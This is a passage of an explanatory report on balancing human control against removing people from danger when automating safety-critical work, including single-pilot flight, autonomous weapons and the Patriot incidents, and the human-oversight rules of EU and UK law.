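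In *The AI Safety Paradox*, Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) found throughout the literature on AI in engineered systems that measurable safety gains often come with new harms, which may fall on people other than those who benefit. They doubt that ordinary cost–benefit analysis can handle such cases, particularly when the harm takes years to appear. Their 333 sources range from peer-reviewed papers to news reports and social media posts, so the review shows that this pattern exists but not how common it is.

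A calculation still seems worth doing if it lists each group separately. It shows the owner that the neighbours need compensating protection, such as a second inspection with a different type of probe or a containment wall around the tank. The robot saves the owner the cost of emptying and cleaning the tank, and part of that money could pay for enough protection to leave neither group worse off.

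### One pilot awake in the cockpit

Some plans to remove a person from a safety-critical job take no one out of danger. In early 2023, EASA was considering a proposal from the plane makers Airbus and Dassault to let one pilot fly alone during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight. Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* describes some of the proposed limits: two pilots would still be in the cockpit for take-off and landing, and pilots with medical conditions or too little experience could not fly alone. The industry wanted the change to help with a labour shortage.

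The second pilot would be asleep on board and would still die in a crash. Even if an airline later flew with one pilot fewer, this would barely reduce expected deaths. If a crash would kill all 300 people on a long-haul flight, leaving one pilot at home reduces expected deaths only if the risk of a crash rises by less than a third of one per cent (300/299 = 1.0033). In the tank, by comparison, each remaining hour of work could become eight times as dangerous before the crew was worse off.

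EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace researchers to find out whether solo cruise flying could be as safe as flying with two pilots. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, combined existing research, interviews with industry, a large survey and two simulator experiments. In the version they studied, one pilot is alone for up to 150 minutes while the other rests. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main reasons were practical:

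- A pilot who is alone may fall ill without anyone noticing. A simulation study suggests that a colleague notices after 90 seconds on average. Available sensors are less accurate, especially when the pilot is only partly incapacitated. Software that looks for illogical inputs has little to work with during a cruise, when the pilot may make no inputs for a long time.
- A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes. The simulator procedure barred the woken pilot from acting or deciding anything for 15 minutes, and most participants found this hard to obey.
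- Nobody checks the solo pilot's decisions. In one simulated emergency, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected this only after the resting pilot had returned.
- The solo pilot has to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots go to the toilet a little more than every two hours on average, so many would struggle to last 150 minutes.

The evidence is stronger on some points than on others. In the simulator experiment, sleepiness had no measurable effect on performance, and crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as after a complete one. But few pilots took part, and the woken pilot was already back in the cockpit when the fire broke out.

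More importantly, Rutten and colleagues couldn't judge whether the manufacturers' planned systems would replace the second pilot's contribution, because the manufacturers hadn't given them details. The study therefore shows that the case for solo flying is unproven, but not that solo flying would cause more accidents. EASA also limits its conclusion to the current cockpit design and the scope of the research.

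The manufacturers argue that cockpits are already highly automated, and that new systems, procedures and training can make up for the missing pilot. DW's *Would you fly with one pilot in the cockpit?* (2025) covers Airbus's work on such automation and the opposition from pilots, who call the plan a gamble with safety. After the study came out, IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, called the result "not a final verdict" but a reminder not to compromise safety for commercial convenience, according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Both sides have money at stake, but the simulator results independently support the pilots' point about cross-checking, while the manufacturers' systems have yet to go through a comparable public test.

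The expected savings are also unclear. Rutten and colleagues describe the aim as reducing the number of pilots needed on long-haul flights. But they expect little economic benefit unless regulators also extend pilots' permitted duty time, and they found no sign of this. Airlines would also have to pay for new systems and training. Perhaps the manufacturers expect the rules on crew size and duty time to change later.

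Saving labour is a legitimate reason to automate, but it changes the standard a system has to meet. A robot that keeps people out of a toxic tank can be slightly worse than an inspector at finding defects and still prevent deaths overall, as the table above shows. A system that only saves wages prevents no deaths that could offset its errors, so it should be at least as safe as the people it replaces. EASA was right to ask for equivalent safety. Many machines do both. A driverless haul truck protects the driver and saves a salary, but the owner should count only the protection when arguing that the truck may be less safe in some other respect.

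Replacing the second pilot would also create a new conflict between detecting illness and protecting the remaining pilot's privacy. A system that detects illness has to monitor the pilot with cameras, eye trackers or heart monitors, and Rutten and colleagues expect that pilots would probably reject such intrusive equipment. Privacy was a major worry in EASA's earlier survey.

### The person who remains takes the blame

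Some organisations settle the conflict between speed and control only on paper, by placing a person next to a machine that acts too fast for them. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish explains what happens to that person after an accident. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system. Elish's argument has roughly four steps:

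1. Automation shifts much of the control from the operator to designers, managers and software.
2. The operator stays at the controls, with limited knowledge of the system and limited power over it.
3. After an accident, the press and the public look for the person who was closest to it.
4. That person takes most of the blame, and people who had as much control or more attract less attention.

Her account of Three Mile Island supports the last two steps quite well. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times blamed it mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had known for weeks that the filters behind the original fault kept clogging, and they had chosen not to shut the reactor down. They had also told workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Even the presidential commission, which described the problems as systemic, wrote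 that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

Elish acknowledges that the operators made serious mistakes, but she argues that they received more of the blame than their control over events justified. The Tempe crash, which she also discusses, fits this argument less well, because the driver could probably have made a difference by watching the road. Elish chose well-known accidents to illustrate a pattern, so we can't infer from them how often it occurs. There are also counterexamples, such as the Überlingen collision, where the official investigators looked well beyond the controller and the crew.

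The argument is most useful before an accident. For each hazard, an owner can write down who could prevent it, what information they would have, and how many seconds they would have to act. If the operator would have less time than a person needs to react, the operator shouldn't be listed for that hazard, and the owner has to name the engineer or manager who decided how the machine responds. A solo pilot who makes an error that a colleague would have caught is in a similar position, because the airline and the regulator would have removed the safeguard. It would be unfair to treat the result as one person's carelessness.

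### Narrow limits

The most cautious way to settle a conflict is to let the machine act alone only under a narrow set of conditions. For example, a proposal for solo cruise flying would have allowed one pilot to fly during cruise only while the autopilot was on, there were no serious faults, and no bad weather lay ahead. If any of these conditions changed, the crew would return to normal two-pilot flying.

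The weak point of an operating envelope is its boundary, where a person must take over from the machine. Conditions can change in seconds, but that person may need half an hour to wake up properly. The envelope is safe only if the machine can handle the new conditions alone until the handover is complete.

Limits also fail when nobody enforces them. In September 2026, the US aviation regulator, the FAA, announced that it would stop letting pilots fly alone in certain Cessna business jets that normally need two pilots. The exemptions that allowed this had strict conditions on training and checks. The National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) reports that the FAA reviewed the exemptions and found incomplete records, training on unsuitable devices, and improper checks, including falsified records. In one category of exemption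 holders, 13 of 14 lost their exemption or failed to get an extension.

The FAA also found that, on single-pilot flights, these jets had accidents at about twice the rate of related Cessna models. Because all the flights had one pilot, the comparison doesn't show how much a second would have helped, but it does suggest that permission to fly alone should depend on the aircraft.

Narrow limits on a robot's use can also leave the most dangerous work to people. If the owner approves a robot only for clean tanks with good access, inspectors still have to enter the dirty and cramped ones, where they are most likely to get hurt.

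### Safe states, and machines that can't stop

Stopping works well as a safe state for a crawler on a tank floor or a truck on an empty road. But it is dangerous to stop the ventilation of a mine or a nuclear building. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and an automated vehicle that stops on a railway crossing could be hit by a train.

These machines need a way to continue with reduced performance. A mine, for example, can have a spare fan with its own power supply and a simple controller that doesn't depend on the AI. For solo flying, Rutten and colleagues say the automatic flight system would have to keep the aircraft safe from the moment the pilot became incapacitated until the other pilot took over. Such backups are expensive because the owner needs a second system that isn't necessary in normal conditions, and it must not share the main system's faults.

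If neither stopping nor continuing is safe and there is no time to ask anyone, no design will give a person control at that moment. Someone has to decide in advance which harm the machine should risk. Engineers shouldn't make that decision alone, because it determines who gets hurt. In a mine, the people underground should have a say.

### Human approval for irreversible actions

Another way to settle the conflict is to let the machine do anything that people can undo, and require approval for the rest. A robot inspecting a storage tank could move and take measurements freely, but an engineer would have to approve any conclusion that the floor is sound for another ten years. Someone who has to approve every movement soon starts clicking "yes" without looking, but an engineer with only a few decisions to approve can take each one seriously.

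This rule fails in three situations. First, an irreversible action may be urgent. The firefighting drone can't take back the water it sprays, but waiting for approval would let the fire spread, which is just as irreversible. Second, small reversible steps can add up to serious harm. A robot that skips one strip of floor does nothing that needs approval, and the engineer later approves a verdict based on incomplete data. Third, in some jobs nearly every action is irreversible. A robot that dismantles contaminated pipework can't undo a cut, so its operator would get hundreds of approval requests a day. Approving a whole cutting plan in advance, as in the previous section, is more realistic.

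### Widening autonomy as evidence accumulates

An owner can also start with close supervision and relax it as the machine proves reliable. EASA plans a similar approach to new cockpit technology. Its rulemaking will focus on systems that support two pilots, and it will consider smaller crews only if these systems are shown to make normal two-pilot flights safer, so passengers keep the protection of a second pilot in the meantime.

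However, two-pilot flights can't fully show how a system would perform without a second person to correct its mistakes and help with emergencies. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million, so normal flights will also provide very few real cases on which to test a detector. Simulators can provide more, but only of the kinds that someone has thought to simulate.

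Success under easy conditions is weak evidence of success under difficult ones, so an owner should extend the limits only to conditions the machine has met in tests. Organisations may also find it much easier to expand a machine's autonomy than to reduce it, especially after reassigning the people who used to do the work. A sensible owner would write down at the start which events, such as one missed serious defect, would put the machine back under close supervision.

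Evidence about the tank robot could be easy to gather. At a site with one serious defect a year, the robot's miss rate may exceed the inspector's by at most 1.9 percentage points. If the robot finds about 160 defects in a row, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1.9% of defects. That many real defects would take 160 years to appear at the site, but a test rig of steel plates could supply 160 artificial flaws in days. Artificial flaws may be easier to find than real corrosion, so the owner would also want to compare the robot with human inspectors in real tanks. The owner can start with tanks that inspectors are due to enter anyway, so that nobody is put in danger just to check the robot.

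## How does the conflict look in the armed forces?

A weapon that replaces a soldier may kill people while working exactly as intended, whereas a robot that inspects storage tanks can kill the neighbours only by doing its job badly, such as by missing corrosion. Who decides to fire therefore matters even if the weapon makes few mistakes. The weapon keeps the soldier away from the fighting but puts civilians, friendly troops and the enemy at risk. Peacetime tests are also weaker evidence for a weapon than for a tank-inspection robot, because an enemy will jam the weapon's signals and disguise targets.

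### Mine clearance, supply and reconnaissance

Many dangerous military jobs don't involve choosing whom to attack. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that an objection to one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, so debates should name the system and its task. The table below therefore treats five tasks separately.

| Task given to a machine | Who is spared | What a mistake can do |
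|---|---|---|
| Clearing mines | Soldiers who would search the ground by hand | Leave a mine that kills someone who trusts the cleared path |
| Carrying supplies | Drivers on roads under fire | Lose the cargo or hit someone on the road |
| Reconnaissance | The patrol | Give a commander a false picture |
| Proposing targets | Few people, since analysts usually work away from the front | Put a civilian building on a target list |
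| Selecting and attacking targets | Soldiers who would have to get within range | Kill the wrong people directly |

Mine clearance and supply resemble the civilian cases. A mine-clearing machine can stop without harming anyone, and a second team can check the ground before others walk on it. The case for automating such work is about as strong as for tank inspection, and a person can keep control without slowing the work much.

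Reconnaissance is harder to classify because armies use what a drone sees to choose targets. A person may still give the order to attack, but that person can rely too much on the system, as the radiologists described earlier did. Wood and colleagues list the concern that military decision-support software could increase harm to civilians, partly because people defer to it. Sending a drone instead of a patrol keeps soldiers out of danger, but that benefit doesn't justify trusting the list of targets.

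An autonomous weapon does the last task in the table. Once someone activates it, it selects and attacks targets based on its sensors, without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Software may be able to recognise a tank, but that is a different kind of task from judging whether destroying it is worth the danger to the people in the next house.

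### What future officers think

*Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Galliott and Wyatt, 2020) reports a survey of more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. Nearly all were between 18 and 24. About 45% were in the army, 33% in the air force and 22% in the navy. The trainees rated how important ten possible benefits and thirteen possible risks were to their willingness to deploy alongside autonomous systems.

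| Benefit or risk | Share who called it important |
|---|---|
| Benefit: less harm to their own forces, to allies or to civilians (three separate items) | 83–89% each |
| Risk: inaccurate targeting and identification | More than 86% |
| Risk: safety | 83% |
| Risk: loss of human control | 75.5% |
| Risk: unclear accountability | 59.4% |
| Benefit: lower costs | 26.5% |
| Benefit: less harm to enemy combatants | Less than 12% |

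Galliott and Wyatt's survey comes closer to comparing removal from danger with human control than the expert panels described earlier. The trainees rated protecting their own forces slightly higher than keeping control, and about as highly as protecting civilians. But they rated benefits and risks in separate lists, and nobody asked them how much control they would give up to save a soldier. Galliott and Wyatt don't report a result for transparency.

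The survey also described four robots with increasing independence and asked whether the trainees would deploy in a team with each. 3% were unwilling when a human operator controlled every function, and 6% when the robot performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. Willingness dropped to 51.7% when the robot could use force in predefined areas according to preprogrammed rules.

Galliott and Wyatt report that a majority of trainees would refuse a fully autonomous lethal robot, but their figures by service don't quite support this. In the navy, 42% of trainees were unwilling, compared with 48% in the army and 50% in the air force, which averages about 47% for the whole sample. The reported majority may also include trainees who were unsure. For the previous robot, Galliott and Wyatt describe almost 52% of army trainees as uncomfortable, and that figure includes the 16% who were unsure.

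Trainee officers know more about military life than most people, but few had commanded anyone, and the survey is more than seven years old. Their answers are best read as the views of people who expected to work beside these machines, not as the judgement of experienced specialists.

### What the public thinks

The second survey, reported in *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), covers the general public rather than experts. It includes answers from 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses varied in lethality and in how much the machine decides.

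| Degree of automation | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Analysing satellite images to find supply routes | Identifying possible targets for air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Suggesting attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | A defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

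In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous lethal system lowest. That system's average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom (3.89). This result is more permissive than the 61% opposition in a 2019 international survey that Galliott and Wyatt cite, which a campaign against these weapons commissioned. The item on the autonomous system described it as defensive, which people may find easier to accept. It was also the only one of the six items to state that no human intervenes, and this wording may partly explain its low score.

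Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether respondents objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. This objection was barely associated with support for the six uses taken together, but it was clearly associated with rejection of the autonomous lethal system. Belief that AI benefits society predicted support much more strongly in both cases.

None of the six items mentioned sparing soldiers. A 2016 American study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggests that this matters a great deal. According to Galliott and Wyatt, opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when respondents were told that the weapons protected US soldiers and were more effective than remotely operated ones. Because the question combined the two advantages, we can't tell how much of the drop was due to protection.

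### The duty to spare soldiers

A commander who sends a soldier to do what a machine could do equally well endangers that soldier needlessly. The philosopher Bradley Strawser defended remotely operated aircraft on this ground in his 2010 article *Moral Predators*. The argument is hard to reject in that form, and it is a military counterpart to the hierarchy of controls.

Keeping people out of danger is a weaker reason for using autonomous weapons than for using remotely operated ones, because remote operation already removes the pilot. Someone who flies a drone from another continent is equally safe whether a person or the software decides to fire. Autonomy adds protection mainly when remote control fails, such as when the enemy jams the signal or an attack comes too fast for a person to respond. It can also help protect pilots of short-range drones, who often work near the front and can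 give away their position by transmitting.

A weapon can provide some of this protection without choosing its own target. Wood and colleagues describe software that guides a weapon over the last part of its flight if it loses contact with its operator. If the operator has already chosen the target, a person has still decided what to attack, but after contact is lost nobody can call the weapon back if a school bus pulls up beside the target.

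Suppose an autonomous weapon saves three soldiers a year but kills one more civilian than the soldiers would have killed (invented figures). On balance, the machine saves two lives a year. But soldiers accept some risk as part of their role, while the civilian didn't, and the law requires armed forces to take precautions for civilians even at some risk to themselves. In the tank example, the owner could use part of the savings to protect the neighbours, but an army can rarely offer a village in a war zone anything comparable.

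The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could make civilians safer. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that doesn't stop, whereas a robot can wait until the threat is certain, because its own side risks losing only the robot. This is the best answer to the worry about shifting risk, but it depends on what commanders order. An army with few robots might set them to shoot early to avoid losing them. A remotely operated robot could also wait, and a person would decide whether to shoot.

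### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons mainly demand meaningful human control. In Jungherr and colleagues' summary of the literature, this means that a person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong and be held responsible for the outcome. As with other machines, it is not enough for a person to have a place in the chain of command. But governments and campaigners disagree about when a person must exercise this control.

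In the strictest version of human control, a person approves each attack after seeing the target, which rules out autonomous weapons. In a looser version, people limit the types of target, the area and the duration beforehand, and the weapon selects targets within those limits. This is the military equivalent of approving an operating envelope. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that diplomats discussed whether people can exercise control before a system selects its target.

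Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) connects control with transparency. The campaign considers users' functional understanding of a system a key part of meaningful control, and holds that nobody can be meaningfully accountable without such control. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people can't meaningfully control.

In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature. A missile is such an object, whereas a bridge becomes a military target only through its use or location. These limits would leave missile defence legal and remove the worst cases of mistaken identity. They wouldn't protect everyone, since a weapon that attacks a tank also kills the crew inside.

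Supporters of human control also make a moral argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. They believe a machine can't appreciate what it means to take a life, so letting it decide whom to kill fails to respect the victim. One reply is that artillery shells and landmines can't appreciate this either. But a gunner considers the target before firing, so the comparison is a stronger objection to a ban on all unattended weapons than to a rule that a person must make the decision.

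The more practical objection is that human approval takes time. If a missile will hit a base in ten seconds, waiting for approval may kill everyone there. Strictly requiring approval therefore conflicts with protecting soldiers, and the American Patriot system shows that adding a person doesn't resolve the conflict.

### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its crew can either approve each launch or supervise while it fires automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

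On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. According to the British military inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery was operating without its full communications equipment. The battery's crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than identifying false alarms. They fired in what they believed was self-defence and killed both men aboard the Tornado. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

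On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US defence official, writes that a missile that didn't exist appeared on the crew's screens, and a superior ordered them to make their launchers ready. In his account, nobody ordered them to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

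A human approved the first launch and supervised the second, but neither arrangement prevented the deaths. In the first case, the human had a minute to decide, too little time to check the computer's output with so little other information. In the second, people misunderstood what their order would do because the machine's mode was not clear to them. A similar problem caused the restart of the driverless trucks in Western Australia, described earlier.

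A 2005 report from the US Defense Science Board pointed to another difficulty, which is that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Patriot faced nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions. If the system mistook one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would produce 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so more than four in five alarms would be false. The error rate is hypothetical, and many flights never came near a Patriot battery, but the imbalance explains why a seemingly accurate system can be dangerous to its own side.

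The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. That is sensible when most objects in the sky are friendly and the crew has a minute to decide. In a heavy missile attack, the same change might lead to more deaths among the soldiers and civilians who live in the areas Patriot defends. A better arrangement would let the crew choose the mode according to the threat, show clearly which mode is active, and provide a reliable second way to identify friendly aircraft.

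### Who is responsible?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the responsibility argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who have surrendered. Sparrow considers who could be to blame:

1. The programmers may have warned that the system could act in ways they can't predict.
2. The commander who deployed it didn't choose this attack and couldn't have foreseen it.
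3. The machine can't be responsible, because punishing it would make no sense.

Sparrow argues that using the weapon is wrong if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes, because waging war justly requires that someone can answer for them.

The second step is weak. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably has made a reckless decision and can be held responsible for it, much as someone who fires into fog can be held responsible for whoever is hit. The state that uses the weapon is also responsible under international law. This reply works when the danger was known, but less well when a weapon passed thorough tests and then failed in a way nobody expected, although the same can happen with an ordinary missile.

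Always blaming the commander would formally close the responsibility gap, but it could create another moral crumple zone unless the armed forces also record, before deployment, who approved the weapon's limits. The Australian trainees were less worried about accountability than about losing control, perhaps because officers already expect to answer for what their units do.

### Would wars become easier to start?

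Leaders who expect few of their own soldiers to die may be more willing to go to war. Journalists, voters and the families of dead soldiers press a government to justify a war or end it, and this pressure could weaken if the country lost mostly machines. The other country's population would still suffer, and the enemy might attack civilians in response because it can't reach any soldiers.

This argument would count against every form of protection. Armour, field hospitals and remotely operated aircraft also reduce casualties on the side that has them, yet nobody proposes leaving soldiers unprotected so that governments will be more careful. Lower risk could also make it easier for a government to stop a massacre it would otherwise ignore. Requiring a parliament to approve the use of force, whether or not soldiers take part, would address the worry better.

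Horowitz's result partly fits the worry, because it suggests that people tolerate these weapons more readily when the weapons protect their own troops. However, people can support a weapon without supporting a war.

A related danger is that two opposing autonomous systems could react to each other within seconds and turn a mistake into a battle before either government knows about it. Protecting soldiers with armour doesn't create this risk. Armed forces could reduce it by keeping autonomous weapons away from tense borders or by not allowing them to return fire beyond a fixed area, though this would limit the weapons' military value.

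### The United Nations talks at the end of 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that 128 countries have ratified it. They decide by consensus, so any of them can block an agreement.

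A group of government experts spent three years preparing the elements of a possible agreement and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, included "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and would have allowed autonomous weapons only where they can comply with the law of war. The wording later changed to "control and human judgment". The experts agreed on the words more than on their meaning. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye said that these terms create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control, according to a third United Nations transcript.

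The treaty's review conference, planned for 16 to 20 November, overran and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Instead, the expert group has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

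Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count of supporters halfway through the conference. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. Activists blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for blocking stronger language. Existing law still applies to these weapons, but at the end of 2026 no treaty specifically covered them.

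### What United States policy requires

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't use the term "meaningful human control". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to use a weapon that then selects its own targets, so a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

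The directive adds several more concrete requirements:

- Developers have to test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon has to stay within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stop or ask for further instructions.
- Trained operators have to be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
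- Senior officials have to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

The requirement to show the system's status addresses the kind of confusion that contributed to the second Patriot incident. Some weapons don't need the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against missiles arriving too fast or in too great a number for people to handle. This exemption gives priority to protecting soldiers when time is shortest and the target is an object. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

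## What do the law and safety regulators put first?

A civilian employer who buys a robot has to comply with two bodies of law with different aims. Workplace safety law requires the employer to avoid danger to workers, or to reduce it if that isn't possible. AI law requires that people be able to oversee a risky system and understand its output. Neither body of law ranks human control, transparency and removal from danger against each other. Both mainly use human supervision to deal with the risks that remain after good design, so they conflict less often than one might expect.

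The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and EU workplace law makes an exception for military duties that inevitably conflict with it.

### The employer's duty to avoid danger

Directive 89/391, adopted in 1989, is the basis of workplace safety law throughout the European Union. It makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work and lists nine principles of prevention, here in shortened form:

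1. Avoid risks.
2. Evaluate the risks that can't be avoided.
3. Combat risks at source.
4. Adapt the work to the individual, partly to relieve monotony.
5. Adapt to technical progress.
6. Replace the dangerous with the non-dangerous or less dangerous.
7. Develop a coherent prevention policy that covers technology, work organisation and working conditions.
8. Give collective protection priority over individual protection.
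9. Give workers appropriate instructions.

The list resembles the hierarchy of controls, and it favours the tank robot over an inspector with breathing apparatus. The fifth principle also requires employers to reconsider old methods. Sending people into tanks may have been acceptable when no suitable robot existed, but it becomes harder to defend once reliable ones are on the market. The fourth principle also covers the robot's supervisor, whose job may be safe but very monotonous.

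The directive requires employers to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology, though it doesn't require employers to automate. Workers, who are missing from most expert panels, therefore have a legal right to be heard at their own site.

Britain's main workplace safety law is the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes it as goal-setting because it states objectives without prescribing how to achieve them. Employers must reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), concerned a miner killed by the collapse of an unsupported section of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an employer has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and may leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate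 to the risk.

The tank robot prevents 0.0038 expected crew deaths a year. Suppose the owner values preventing one death at £2 million and considers a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeds three times the benefit (both figures are invented). The benefit is 0.0038 × £2 million = £7,600 a year, so the owner should accept an extra cost of up to £22,800 a year for the robot. The robot also saves the cost of emptying and cleaning the tank, so it may cost less than manual inspection. If it does, the owner can't use cost as a reason to keep sending people in.

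The 1974 Act also protects people who don't work for the employer, so the owner has to include the neighbours in the assessment. If prosecuted, the owner has to prove that doing more wasn't reasonably practicable.

The European Commission argued that the British test was too lenient to comply with the directive, but the EU's Court of Justice dismissed the case in 2007 because the Commission hadn't proved this. Under both systems, employers decide much of the balance through their risk assessments, but they must first consider whether anyone needs to be exposed at all.

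### What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some AI that performs safety functions. The Act distinguishes the provider, usually the company that develops the system, from the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output. Supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limitations and known risks. | Use the system according to the instructions. |
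| Human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Build in oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer, or both. | Assign people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. |

The transparency duty in RGPD's *Article 13* requires systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. This doesn't necessarily require an account of the system's reasoning. An opaque corrosion detector with well-documented limits could probably comply if engineers can tell what its results mean and when to distrust them.

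Article 14 covers oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current official wording, lists what a provider has to enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
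- intervene, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Most of this matches the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for effective oversight. Whether an overseer is rested and free of conflicting goals depends on the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* covers this only in general terms, by requiring deployers to give overseers authority and support.

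The Act requires oversight in addition to safe design. Article 14 directs it particularly at risks that persist after the provider has met the other requirements. Under the Act's risk management rules, providers first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control what remains, then inform and train deployers. This order resembles the hierarchy of controls, although the Act doesn't include removing workers from danger as a separate aim.

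### New dates, and a separate route for machines

Most duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

- From 2 December 2027, the duties apply to systems for purposes listed in the Act, including certain safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity.
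- From 2 August 2028, they apply to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

A model on the market before the relevant date generally doesn't have to comply until its design changes significantly. This exemption also covers new units of the same model, so a company could keep buying an older system for years without the new protections. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030.

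The Omnibus moved machines to a part of the AI Act where Articles 13 and 14 don't apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the legislators. These must apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a publication by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, says the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than drop them, but that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain.

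The change leaves one gap, because the European Union's list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect omits Article 26, on the deployer's duties. A manufacturer will therefore have to make a machine that people can oversee, but the AI Act won't oblige the quarry or factory that buys it to appoint someone competent to oversee it. That duty will have to come from workplace safety law, which requires employers to train workers and provide safe equipment but doesn't define oversight of AI. The gap may be small if inspectors enforce those requirements well.

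The Omnibus also clarified that a component counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that software that only assists users or optimises performance doesn't automatically qualify if its failure creates no safety risk.

It is unclear how these rules apply to the tank robot's corrosion software. The software doesn't keep the crawler safe, but a wrong verdict can lead to a leak that kills people nearby. A supplier could call it an inspection aid, while a regulator could call it a safety component because of the consequences of failure. Even as a safety component, it would be high-risk under the product rules only if the product also needed an independent safety assessment. The software could therefore face weaker legal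 safeguards than software that stops a robot arm from hitting someone, even though it makes the most consequential decision in the tank.

### Machines that learn or move by themselves

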